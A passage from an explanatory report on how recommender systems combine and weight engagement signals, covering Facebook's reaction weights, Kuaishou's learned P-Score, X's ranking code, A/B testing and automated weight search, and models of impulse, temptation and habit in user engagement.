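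In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favor "meaningful social interactions", with the stated aim of getting people to talk to friends and family rather than passively watch videos. Hagey and Horwitz reported in the Wall Street Journal (*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*, 2021) that the underlying point system gave 1 point for a like, 5 for a reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a "significant" comment, message or reshare. It then applied multipliers based on how close the two people were.

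A comment takes more effort than a like, which suggests it means more to the person who writes it, but people also write long comments when they are furious. A Facebook staff member warned in an internal document that favoring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic material and low-quality news. Other internal memos reported a similar problem with reshares.

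Facebook users left 429 million angry reactions a week, compared with 63 billion likes, according to a 2020 document. Even if each angry reaction had counted as five likes, together they would have added only about 3% as many points as likes did. But they were concentrated on certain posts, where their weight could change the ranking. Suppose one post has a 10% chance of a like, and another has a 5% chance of a like and a 2% chance of an angry reaction. The second post ranks higher, by 0.15 to 0.10, if an angry reaction is worth five likes, but lower, with a score of 0.08, if it is worth one and a half.

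Facebook cut the weight of an anger reaction to four likes in 2018, cut all the emoji reactions to one and a half likes in 2020, and in September of that year set anger to zero and raised love and sad to two. After the last change, the company's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and less disturbing or violent material. Their activity on Facebook did not fall.

This evidence comes from leaked documents, and outsiders can't check the analyses behind them. It also concerns one rare reaction, so it doesn't show that Facebook could have cut the weight on comments with as little effect on activity. Still, for at least three years the company had rewarded a reaction that, by its own measurements, brought users worse material and didn't increase their overall activity. Its staff could identify and fix the problem because anger had a separate term in the formula.

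### Learned combination

Some newer systems, such as OneRec from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, don't have such a line. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a single generative model that replaces the usual stages of retrieval and ranking. Each video has a short code, and the model writes out the codes of videos to recommend, much as a chatbot writes words. To train the model to do more than imitate past behavior, Kuaishou's engineers needed a measure of how good each recommended video was for the user.

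The company considered combining the predicted reactions with a hand-tuned weighted sum, but chose to train a second network instead. This network has a separate branch to predict each kind of reaction. A final layer takes the branches' internal outputs, along with information about the user and the video, and produces one number, the P-Score (for "preference score"). During training, the generative model proposes several videos for a user, the second network scores them, and the training procedure makes the generative model more likely to propose the higher-scoring ones. The reactions are therefore combined during training, so there is no sum to calculate when a user opens the app.

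A learned combination can give the same reaction a different weight for each user. A comment may be a stronger sign of interest from someone who rarely comments than from someone who comments on everything, and one fixed weight can't reflect that. Kuaishou reported that OneRec raised the time people spent in its main app by 0.54% and in a lighter version of the app by 1.24%. These results measure only time spent, and they are for the whole system, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the P-Score, OneRec's learned combination.

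Learning the combination doesn't remove the company's choice of what to value. The P-Score learns from the labels for all the reactions at once, and a simplified case shows what that implies. Let a single output q try to match several yes-or-no labels, with the standard error for probabilities (cross-entropy) and a training weight λₖ on each label. The q that makes the expected error smallest is

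q = Σₖ λₖpₖ / Σₖ λₖ,

which is a weighted average of the reaction probabilities. The old weights are back, in the form of training settings. If the engineers set all the λₖ equal, frequent reactions such as watching past a few seconds dominate the average and rare ones such as reports hardly register. A real network will depart from this ideal, but someone still has to decide which reactions go into the training data and how much each error counts.

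Another paper from Kuaishou, *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation* (2025), keeps a separate ranking stage but replaces its handwritten formula with a transformer. The transformer processes all the candidates together, so a video's score can depend on the other candidates. According to the paper, no single recorded signal fully captures whether a user was satisfied. The network therefore has no correct answer to learn from, and the engineers have to build a substitute from the signals they have. Other ways of setting the weights have the same problem.

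### What becomes harder to inspect

When a platform's formula is written down, anyone who has the weights can break a post's score into parts and see, for example, that replies put it on top. They can also ask what would happen under different weights. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) depends on this kind of access. It simulates Twitter's ranker with the published weights for likes, retweets and replies, and varies only the scoring rule. No weight for quotes was published, so the simulation assumes a value of 2.

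Engineers have less direct control over the score when a network learns how to combine the predicted reactions. The weight of a like relative to a reply can differ between users, and between videos for the same user, so an engineer who wanted to stop rewarding anger could not just set one weight to zero. Removing the angry reaction from the training labels would require retraining, and the network might still score the same posts highly because other reactions, such as comments, tend to accompany anger.

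Written weights can also make a system seem more open than it is if the important judgments are made in the predictions. X's 2023 code, for example, multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for those who didn't. Narayanan noted that these multipliers didn't reveal how much further the posts traveled, because a score affects reach through a long interaction between users and the system. But anyone could see that the boost existed. Bekavac and Mayer found that the multipliers no longer ran in the 2025 release. Instead, the author's verification status was an input to the prediction model, which might raise a post's score because of it, lower it or ignore it, and a full list of ranking weights would not show which.

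They found the same difficulty with labels. The 2025 code could attach judgments by Grok to each post, including whether it was spam or low quality and how much it resembled "slop". The release defined none of these terms. Publishing the prompts and the model would help, but rerunning the model on the same post might produce a different label. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, likewise considers X's newer code less transparent than it first appears, because a trained model now controls the selection.

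Outsiders could still test a learned system if the company let them run it. Bekavac and Mayer suggest asking X to score matched posts with the author's verification switched on and off, and the same method would work on a P-Score. An auditor could raise the predicted chance of an angry comment, hold everything else fixed and record how much the score changes for thousands of users. That would give an average weight and show how much it varies, which a table of fixed weights can't do. This test requires access to the working model, whereas anyone with a copy of the configuration file could check the 2023 formula by hand.

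## How are the weights in the score chosen?

At most platforms, staff choose the weights and test them on live users. Engineers have automated parts of this work with algorithms that search for good weights or learn them from recorded data. Some researchers have instead tried to infer from behavior whether a user valued an item.

### Judgment checked by A/B tests

Suppose an engineer suspects that replies count for too much. She lowers the reply weight from 13.5 to 10 for a random 1% of users, keeps it at 13.5 for another 1%, and compares the two groups after two weeks. If the first group visits more often and no other important metric has fallen, the company may adopt the new weight for everyone.

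Milli, Pierson and Garg report in *Choosing the Right Weights* (2023) that employees usually set weights using such tests, user surveys and their own judgment. At ShareChat, an Indian social media company, for example, engineers first looked for the weights whose combined score correlated best with retention, then adjusted them by hand over several rounds of A/B tests. Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues, in *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024), call this approach effective but laborious, because there are so many possible settings. Ten weights with three candidate values each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations.

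Companies often judge a test by a different metric from the one they ultimately care about. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four levels of objective. The ranking formula contains predictions, such as the chance of a click. Teams decide whether to launch a change based on what users did during a test of a week or two. Over 6 to 12 months, a team may compare users who received its changes with a holdout group who did not. The company tracks totals such as daily users and revenue. The claim that a platform "maximizes engagement" can therefore be true at only some of these levels.

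Staff also rely on rules of thumb. In a workshop that Cunningham and his co-authors drew on, people from seven large platforms thought that reactions requiring more time, effort or intent, such as a long comment, a bookmark or a follow, tend to be more valuable for retention. But they knew of no agreed method for finding the weights that maximize retention. Experiments can test only a few settings of the weights. Records of ordinary use cover far more behavior, but people who comment a lot differ from other users in ways that are hard to correct for.

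Companies also must decide how much evidence to require before launching a change. *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Long-Term Experimentation* (2025) treats each launch as a noisy step toward or away from the best setting. In its model, a company that launches only changes that pass a one-sided test at the 5% level takes twice as long to reach the best setting as one that uses a 40% level. The stricter rule lets through fewer bad changes but also rejects many small improvements.

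### Automated search

Bayesian optimization reduces the number of settings a company has to test by using the results so far to choose which to test next. Facebook had already used it dozens of times, including to tune a ranking system, when it described the method in *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments* (2017).

Engineers first choose which weights to vary, the allowed range for each, the metric to raise and the limits on other metrics. They then test a batch of settings at once, usually 8 to 64 at Meta, each on its own random group of users. A statistical model called a Gaussian process fits a smooth surface to the results. It predicts the outcome of every untested setting, with a margin of error that grows with distance from the tested ones. The software picks the next batch from settings that are predicted to do well or are uncertain enough that they might. Each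 round can take weeks, so the engineers usually have to stop after two to four.

It is reasonable to assume that the surface is smooth. The outcome is an average over perhaps millions of people, so a small change in a weight should change that average only slightly.

In *Bayesian Optimization for Policy Search via Online-Offline Experimentation*, Letham and Bakshy (2019) used the method on Facebook's News Feed and added a simulator to reduce the number of live tests needed. The simulator replayed past sessions under new weights and used Facebook's prediction models to estimate how many comments or clicks would have followed. Its results correlated with those of live tests but tended to exaggerate the effects, probably because it didn't account properly for people's limited time and attention. Letham and Bakshy also tested some of the same settings live so that the Gaussian process could model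 how simulated and live results were related, which made even biased simulations useful.

Meta later used a similar idea for outcomes that take time to appear. *Experimenting, Fast and Slow* (Feng, Daulton and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which one long test follows a fixed set of settings for two weeks or more, while a series of short tests, each lasting a few days or even hours, tries new settings. The model learns from the long test how early effects relate to later ones and uses this to correct the short tests. Early results can mislead, as in one test of a retrieval system at Meta, where the setting that led on the first day was no longer the best a week later. The parallel design takes no longer than a single long test, and Meta credits it with more than 30 major launches a year across its products. In simulations built from experiments on Instagram's feed, with seven or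 ten weights to tune, it also found better settings than the usual method of running one round of tests after another.

"Long-term" in this work means weeks, but some effects of ranking take months to appear. The search also ignores harms that the engineers leave out of the objective or the limits. Feng and colleagues say that first-time users often forget some of these limits. For example, an engineer who asks only for higher video upload quality may get a setting that uploads everything at high quality and fails on slow connections.

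### Learning weights from logged data

Jeunen and his co-authors used a different approach at ShareChat, which needs one large randomized dataset instead of a sequence of tests. They gave 4.5 million users randomly varied weights on nine predicted behaviors and recorded what those users did over three weeks. From such data one can estimate how a new way of choosing weights, called a policy, would have performed:

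estimated value = (1/N) Σᵢ [π(aᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ)] × rᵢ.

Here aᵢ is the set of weights that user i received and rᵢ is the outcome, such as whether the user came back. The ratio is the probability of those weights under the new policy, π, divided by their probability under the randomization, π₀. If the new policy would use a set of weights three times as often as the randomization did, each user who received it counts three times.

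Few users will have received weights close to any given proposal, so some estimates rest on a small number of people. Choosing the policy with the highest estimate would tend to select one whose few users happened to be unusually active. The researchers instead maximized the lower end of a confidence interval, which favors policies with more evidence behind them. Standard intervals were too narrow when there was little evidence, so the researchers widened them according to how many users effectively contributed to the estimate.

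How the weights are randomized also affects how much evidence there is. The researchers recommend a bell-shaped distribution, which keeps more users close to the current settings than a uniform draw from a range around them does. With eight weights, only 0.8⁸, or about 17%, of uniform draws fall in the middle 80% of the range on every weight.

Retention turned out to be too noisy a target. The interval for its improvement included gains of up to 300%, which no change in ranking could plausibly achieve. The researchers replaced it with a learned reward, a combination of metrics that had been good at detecting effects on the company's main goal in past A/B tests. They then tried the resulting weights for two weeks on two short-video platforms. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the relative change:

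| Metric | Platform A, 6.4 million users | Platform B, 10 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Users returning the next day | −0.05% to +0.07% | +0.01% to +0.25% |
| Time on the platform | −0.07% to +0.34% | +0.08% to +1.14% |
| Heavy users | +0.07% to +0.30% | −0.07% to +0.51% |
| Learned reward | +0.04% to +0.27% | +0.03% to +0.51% |

The learned reward, a substitute for retention, rose on both platforms. Next-day return, the retention measure, clearly rose on platform B, where each type of feed had its own weights, but showed no detectable improvement on platform A.

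### Value as a hidden variable

These methods all look for weights that raise some company metric. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, instead wanted to estimate the probability that a user valued a tweet, given everything the user did with it. They treated value as a hidden yes-or-no variable, V, that influences behavior, much as psychologists treat intelligence or depression. They tested the idea on tweets that Twitter recommended to millions of users through notifications.

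To connect the hidden variable to the data, the method needs an anchor, one behavior whose relation to value is known in advance. The researchers chose the rare click on "see less often" and assumed that nobody clicks it on a tweet they value:

P(V = 1 | see less often) = 0.

A simplified version shows how much follows from this. Suppose that users click "see less often" with the same probability c on every tweet they don't value. Then, for tweets that received some behavior b,

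P(V = 1 | b) = 1 − P(see less often | b) / c.

The researchers assumed that half of all notifications were valued, which makes c twice the overall rate of "see less often" clicks. If that rate is 1%, c is 2%. If people click "see less often" on 0.5% of the tweets they retweet, the probability that they valued a retweeted tweet is 1 − 0.5/2 = 75%.

The simple version fails for ordinary clicks. People often open a tweet to find out what it is before deciding they want fewer like it, so "see less often" is more common among opened tweets. The formula therefore counts opening a tweet as evidence against valuing it. On Twitter's data, it gave clicking a "probability" of −1.19, which the researchers set to zero.

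Their solution was a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which variables directly affect which others. Value has an arrow to every behavior except seeing the notifications tab. Clicking or opening a notification has arrows to replying, liking and retweeting, because a user must open the tweet first. The full network also has arrows from clicking and opening to "see less often", so its probability can depend on whether the user has looked at the tweet. The table shows the estimated probability that the user valued a tweet, given one behavior:

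| Behavior | No arrows between behaviors | Without arrows to "see less often" | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking the notification | 0 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Replying | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Liking | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Retweeting | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Lingering more than 20 seconds | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Quoting | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The network can also give a behavior different meanings in different circumstances, which a weighted sum can't do. A long session is strong evidence of value (0.91) if the user opened the app from the notification, but weaker evidence (0.64) if the user was already in the app.

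The anchor can fail when someone enjoys a tweet but clicks "see less often" because the notification arrived during dinner. The method also assumes that the click carries the same information about value whether or not the user opened the tweet first. Other anchors have problems too. For example, people may like a tweet to bookmark it or to end a conversation, rather than because they value it.

Users also don't necessarily value the tweets on which they rarely click "see less often." People quote tweets to mock them, yet the network counts a quote as certain proof of value. Perhaps people who enjoy being angry at a tweet do want more like it, but this sense of "value" differs from what they would endorse on reflection.

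The numbers also depend on the assumption that users valued none of the notifications sent at random. The researchers compared these with notifications chosen by Twitter's algorithm to estimate how often people open tweets they do and don't value. They checked that the final ordering of behaviors looked sensible, but did not compare it with survey answers. The method replaces a long list of weights with an anchor and a diagram, which are easier to debate, but the results can change a lot if either is wrong.

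### Faithful, predictable and hard to manipulate

Even a behavior that reliably indicates value may deserve a small weight if the system predicts it badly or creators can easily provoke it. Milli, Pierson and Garg study these trade-offs in a model with one user and two producers, whose items the system ranks. The user would value item 1 more on reflection than item −1. The system's prediction for item i is a list with one number for each behavior:

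y(i) = v(i) + b(i) + ξ(i) + e(i).

Here v(i) is the item's true value and b(i) is the user's tendency to engage for other reasons, such as curiosity about a headline. The term ξ(i) is random prediction error, and e(i) is the producer's effort to provoke the behavior without improving the item.

The value-faithfulness of behavior j, VFⱼ, is how much higher its prediction is, on average, for the better item when neither producer manipulates the behavior. Its noisiness, Σⱼ, is the variance of its prediction error. Its resistance to manipulation is Aⱼ, where a producer who puts effort eⱼ into manipulating the behavior bears a cost of ½Aⱼeⱼ².

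The weights that give the user the best chance of seeing the better item first are

wⱼ ∝ VFⱼ / Σⱼ.

A behavior should get more weight if it is more faithful to value and less if it is harder to predict. Predictions of rare behaviors are often noisy. Suppose bookmarks have a faithfulness of 0.6 and a variance of 0.09, while likes have 0.4 and 0.04. The ratios of faithfulness to variance are 6.7 for bookmarks and 10 for likes, so likes get 1.5 times the weight of bookmarks, even though a bookmark indicates value better.

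Producers respond to the weights. In equilibrium, where neither producer gains by changing their effort alone, both choose

eⱼ = f × wⱼ / Aⱼ,

where f measures how likely a little extra effort is to change which item comes first. Both producers put more effort into behaviors that have a high weight and are cheap to manipulate. Because their efforts are equal, they cancel out in the ranking, so the best weights for the user stay the same. But both producers have paid for the effort, which makes them worse off than if neither had bothered. The results for users and producers therefore differ:

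| If a behavior becomes | User, under the user's best weights | Producers, under the producers' best weights |
|---|---|---|
| more faithful to value | better off | better off |
| noisier | worse off | better or worse off |
| harder to manipulate | no change | better off |

Both producers put in more effort when noise is moderate than when it is very low or very high, because a small effort is then more likely to change the result. With very little noise, the better item wins almost every time, and a small effort by either producer would not change that. With very high noise, luck decides the order, so effort is again mostly wasted. For example, with one behavior given a weight of 1, an average gap of 1 between the two items and normally distributed noise in that gap, f is about 0.0005 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, 0.24 when it is 1, and 0.10 when it is 4.

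The finding that manipulation leaves users unaffected depends on the strong assumptions that manipulation is equally hard for both producers and doesn't change an item's value. If the maker of the worse item were better at writing clickbait, the two producers' efforts would not cancel out. Facebook's experience also suggests that weights change what people produce. According to leaked documents cited in the paper, political parties in the EU felt forced by the 2018 "meaningful social interactions" change to post more negative messages, and the change even led them toward more extreme policies. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, warned Facebook that the change encouraged the production of divisive content. When the available posts get worse, users lose even if the ranking picks the best of them.

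### A test on Facebook links

Milli and her co-authors tried their formula on a dataset of about 70 million links shared on Facebook, considering only likes and Facebook's five emoji reactions. As a stand-in for value, they assumed that a "love" reaction was worth one unit and that any other reaction was worth its correlation with "love". For each month of 2017, they calculated weights and used them to rank the following month's links that had at least 100,000 views.

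They compared three sets of weights. One followed the formula above, one used faithfulness alone and ignored noise, and one gave a like 1 point and every other reaction 5, as Facebook then did. The formula gave the most weight to "love" and "wow", whereas faithfulness alone favored "love" and "like". The formula's top links had more total value and less misinformation than those of the other two rankings, and they came from news sites that experts rated more highly.

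The weights that ignored noise produced less value even by the "love"-based standard, which supports the claim that noise matters. This result is little evidence on whether "love" is the right standard. The lower misinformation is better evidence on that question, because the weights did not target it. But the researchers re-ranked old data using the same predictions for every user, and producers had no chance to respond to the new weights. The researchers also estimated reactions from the same month they were ranking, which a live system could not do.

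### Choosing a long-term target

A company that wants to maximize retention over six months can't wait six months after every test. It needs a short-run proxy, and the simplest is the early effect on the same metric. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop where 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities agreed that this proxy is often hard to improve on. An analysis of 200 A/B tests at Netflix found that the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases.

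Two months is still short, and the exceptions include changes to content quality, which matter greatly for the choice of weights. In two such cases, a two-week test would have been misleading about the long-term effect. Facebook removed several quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users, including one that pushed down clickbait. After a month the group was more active by most measures, but after two years it was less active. YouTube lost 0.5% of watch time in the first three weeks after it demoted "trashy" videos, but by three months watch time had recovered and was higher than in the comparison group.

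*Targeting for Long-Term Outcomes* develops a more elaborate method, which predicts outcomes that haven't been observed yet. A music or film service could train a model on past customers to predict from their first few weeks of behavior whether they would still subscribe after six months. The service would then use the model to predict six-month outcomes for people in a new experiment, and choose the policy with the best predictions.

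This works only if the early behavior captures the whole effect of the policy. If a new ranking leaves the first month's listening unchanged but slowly bores people, the predictions will miss it. Early listening can also predict whether people stay subscribed without causing them to stay. People with more free time listen more now and are more likely to stay subscribed, but making someone listen more doesn't give them free time. In a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, a music service, predictions based on non-experimental data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. Sigerson and colleagues therefore prefer to learn such relationships from past long-run experiments, although few platforms have run enough of them.

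The proxy and the real goal can also be combined. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, gives the proxy's measured effect a weight of a and the effect on the company's main goal, its "north star", a weight of 1 − a. A small test can barely detect an effect on a goal such as retention, so most of the weight should go to the proxy. The weight a should fall as the number of users in the test grows, and it should be larger for a proxy whose effects closely track those on the goal.

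### Why a proxy gets worse when it becomes the target

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In recommenders, part of the problem is statistical. Suppose a company tests 64 sets of weights that are all exactly as good as the current ones, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.1%. The best set will on average appear about 0.23% better than the current weights, just by chance. This overestimate grows as the company compares more sets. Larger samples and cautious estimates like ShareChat's reduce it.

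More data does not help if optimizing the proxy changes how it relates to the goal. People who are active seven days after joining an experiment may also tend to be active after sixty days, because both reflect how much they like the app. A team that sends everyone a notification every seven days can raise seven-day activity without making anyone like the app more. One participant in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe gave this as an example of "metric gaming".

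Creators can also make a proxy less reliable, as they did with clickbait when YouTube ranked by clicks. The company can then change the weights, but creators will adapt to the new ones too. Periodic long-run experiments can show that a proxy no longer predicts an outcome, but only if they measure that outcome.

### What more data cannot decide

If two sets of weights lead to the same retention but one produces more comments and the other more reading, retention data can't show which is better. *Pessimistic Off-Policy Multi-Objective Optimization* (2023) uses software to learn several policies that make different trade-offs, then has a human decision maker pick one. Data can rule out a policy if another does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one, but the choice among the rest depends on how much each objective matters.

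Retention itself is a debatable goal. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) argues that recommenders should serve people's deliberate, forward-looking preferences, and suggests checking whether many users regret their time on the platform or feel a loss of control. A habit that people regret may increase retention. Even if a company measured both regret and retention precisely, it would still have to decide how much retention to give up to reduce regret.

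Someone also has to decide whose outcomes count, both among users and between users and producers. An average gives the same weight to a gain for people who already spend three hours a day in the app as to an equal gain for occasional visitors, and short tests tend to overrepresent the most active users. In Milli, Pierson and Garg's model, the best weights for producers depend on how easy a behavior is to manipulate, but the best weights for users do not. According to Jeunen and his co-authors, Spotify has set weights with a formula meant to be fair to both listeners and artists. Listening data can help Spotify predict what each group would gain or lose under that formula, but the company still has to choose what counts as fair.

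## Why do people engage with things they do not value?

Every method for choosing weights treats at least some behavior as a sign that a user valued an item. This assumption fails if people often click on, watch or answer things they would rather have skipped. People might do this for several reasons, each of which leads to different predictions.

| Explanation | Why people engage | What it predicts |
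|---|---|---|
| Impulse | They react before they have thought about it | People will accept limits on their own future use, or even pay for them |
| Habit | Past use increases the present urge | A temporary cut in use keeps use lower for weeks afterward |
| Misleading appearance | The headline promises more than the item delivers | People regret the click afterward but didn't want anyone to stop them beforehand |
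| Social trap | Staying away costs more when everyone else is there | People won't quit alone but would welcome everyone quitting |
| Mistaken answers | They do value the items but say otherwise | The gap shrinks when an answer costs money or has consequences |

More than one of these can apply to the same person on the same evening.

### Impulse and reflection

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest wants a refill, when the guest is hoping someone will take the bowl away. The paper's model assumes that the platform's only goal is to make users happy, but that it can observe only how long they stay.

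The user in the model has two decision makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts to the item just seen. System 2 looks ahead. It decides whether to visit at all and, whenever system 1 is quiet, whether to leave. Four quantities describe a visit:

- v̄ is the average value of an item to system 2.
- W is what system 2 could have gained elsewhere in the time one item takes.
- q, the "span", is the chance after each item that system 2 still wants more.
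- p, the "moreishness", is the chance that an item makes system 1 carry on to the next one automatically.

While system 2 is interested, each item brings a net gain of v̄ − W, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that the items are worth nothing to system 2, but the user can't leave until system 1 lets go. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, each at a cost of W. Therefore

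expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the net value would be negative, system 2 stays away and both figures are zero.

Suppose that W is 1, v̄ is 1.5 and q is 0.9, and that the platform gradually makes its videos more moreish:

| Moreishness p | Items per visit | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
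| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0 (the user stops visiting) | 0 |

As p increases, engagement rises steadily while the user's welfare falls. Just above p = 0.83 the user quits, which the platform could not have predicted from earlier session lengths. In this example, engagement is highest at the p where a visit is worth nothing to the user.

Engagement and welfare can also rise together. If p stays at zero and q rises from 0.9 to about 0.93, the videos stay interesting for longer. The average visit again grows from 10 items to 14, but its net value rises from 5 to 7. A company that tracks average session length would see the same improvement in both cases.

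A change to the content often affects several quantities at once. For example, a livelier presentation may make a video both more valuable and harder to stop watching. If v̄ is 1.5 + p in the example above, the user's welfare is highest when p is about 0.68, with visits of 12 items and a net value of 9.7. Beyond that point engagement keeps growing, up to 24 items per visit, while the net value falls to zero. A platform that eliminated all appeal to impulse would therefore leave this user worse off than one that kept some.

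Engagement can be a poor measure of value even when users do not act on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the content that maximizes engagement differs from the content that maximizes welfare, it is either more moreish or has a longer span and a lower value. A repair tutorial stretched over ten videos is an example of the second case. With p at zero and W at 1, a concise series with v̄ = 3 and q = 0.5 takes two videos and is worth 4 to the user. A padded one with v̄ = 1.3 and q = 0.9 takes ten videos and is worth 3. The user of the padded series has no self-control problem, so a time limit would only stop her before she finished the repair.

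A platform can use the model to find out which kind of content it has. It can survey people after a visit to see whether satisfaction rises with visit length. A rise followed by a fall would suggest content that is valuable but also very moreish. It can count how many people visit, as well as how long they stay, since longer visits by fewer people are a bad sign. It can also suggest breaks, which give people held only by system 1 a chance to leave, while those who are still interested will carry on. If many people leave right after a break, the content is probably moreish.

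Ranking systems may favor impulse partly because quick reactions are easier to predict. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that quick reactions are more frequent and more consistent across people than considered judgments, so a system trained on behavior learns them best. The argument is conceptual and offers no new data, but it fits the formula of Milli, Pierson and Garg, which gives more weight to predictable behaviors.

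The two-system model also assumes that users know what a visit is worth to them on average, so nobody keeps visiting at a loss. But people who underestimate how long they will stay could keep visiting even if it leaves them worse off than if they never visited. The model also treats system 2's preferences as the person's actual preferences from the start, so its results can't be evidence that they are.

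### Temptation and the alternatives to watching

The two-system model is about staying too long. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, model a different problem, choosing the wrong item. Each item has some enrichment u, which is whatever the user really wants to get out of watching, and some temptation v, which is its immediate pull. The user picks the option with the highest value of

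λu + (1 − λ)v,

where λ is the importance of enrichment in the choice. The options include something off the platform, such as another app, studying or sleep. Ratings follow the same formula with a higher λ, on the assumption that people reflect more when they rate a film than when they choose one. Both kinds of feedback therefore mix enrichment with temptation, in different proportions, and comparing them makes it possible to estimate each separately.

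In the researchers' simulations λ was typically about 0.25 for choices and 0.75 for ratings. With those values and some invented scores:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Celebrity gossip | 2 | 8 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Scrolling another app | 1 | 7 | 5.5 | not rated |
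| Studying for an exam | 9 | 2 | 3.75 | not rated |

A recommender trained on ratings would offer the documentary, but if the user can scroll another app instead, she will do that and get an enrichment of 1. The science show is less enriching than the documentary but tempting enough that she will watch it, so she gets 6. If the recommender also offers gossip, she will choose that and get only 2. In the usual theory, an extra option can't make a user worse off, because she can ignore it.

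If the alternative is studying, the science show becomes a bad recommendation because it draws her away from something worth 9. The platform would serve her better by offering the dull documentary or nothing at all. The best rule is to recommend the item i that maximizes

P(user chooses i) × u(i) + P(user does not) × average enrichment of the alternatives.

Few companies would want to recommend something in order to get the user to leave, and doing so would also require them to find out what their users do elsewhere. Anwar and colleagues suggest asking users in brief surveys.

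One author had a Netflix subscription when the company still mailed DVDs, and ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* first. The author returned the disc unwatched four months later, and finally saw the film on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do. The anecdote illustrates the difference between recommending an enriching film and getting someone to watch it.

The researchers tested their rule on 1,000 simulated users and 250 items. It produced more enrichment than ranking by clicks, ratings, pure enrichment or pure temptation. When the alternatives off the platform were worse than the items on it, even ranking by clicks did better than ranking by pure enrichment, because it kept people away from the alternatives. A second test used films and ratings from MovieLens, a film-rating site. The data doesn't record what the site recommended, so the researchers simulated the recommendations.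 They also assumed that temptation didn't affect the ratings, and used their own model to generate the users' choices. Since no real person made choices in either test, the results show what would follow if the model were right.

Kleinberg and colleagues note that their model suits Netflix or YouTube better than a social media feed. On a feed, seeing a short post is nearly the same as consuming it, so there is hardly a separate moment of choice. They also found that adding options to a menu of videos can be a problem. If each of ten thumbnails has a 10% chance of triggering an impulse, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. But a bigger menu is also more likely to contain something the user values, so a smaller one isn't always better.

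### Inferring value from return visits

A platform might learn what people value without asking them, by looking at whether they come back. A person may stay an extra half hour on impulse, but opening the app again next week looks more like a decision. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) builds on this idea with a method that assumes impulse and real value, or "utility", both make another visit more likely, but that the effect of impulse fades sooner.

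The mathematical tool is a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. Seismologists use such models for aftershocks. Here the events are visits, and the rate of new visits is

μ + Σ (α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s)),

where the sum runs over past visits and s is the time since each one. The base rate μ covers visits that would happen anyway. A past visit triggers α₁ further visits on average through impulse and α₂ through utility, and both numbers depend on what the user saw. The decay rates β₁ and β₂ set how quickly each effect fades. In the researchers' main simulations β₁ was 4 and β₂ was 1, so after one unit of time the impulse effect had fallen to 2% of its initial strength and the utility effect to 37%.

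If a kind of video is followed by a burst of visits that soon fades, the method attributes those visits to impulse. If users keep coming back for longer, it attributes the visits to utility and recommends more videos of that kind. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the method can separate the two effects with enough data, provided that the effects decay at different rates and users see a sufficient variety of items. When they made the rates equal in a simulation, the method could no longer identify what the user valued.

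All the experiments used synthetic data generated by the model itself. In the test that varied the decay rates, the method had 1,024 samples of 1,000 visits from one simulated user. At ten visits a day, a real person would need about 280 years to produce that many visits. The researchers suggest that a platform could pool the data of similar users, but it would then have to assume that those users want the same things.

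Habit is a more basic difficulty, because the method treats any long-lasting effect of a visit as utility, and habit is one such effect. If using an app this month makes a person want to use it next month, her return visits will look like evidence of value whether or not the app did her any good. The researchers say they do not model long-term addictive behavior. They expect their method to be a better guide than engagement on average, because other studies have found that utility and long-term retention tend to go together. Whether habit distorts the inference depends on how strong it is and how long it lasts, and there is experimental evidence on both.

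### An experiment on habit and self-control

For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements in 2020. Participants installed an app that recorded screen time on their Android phones. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers randomly assigned two treatments, independently of each other.

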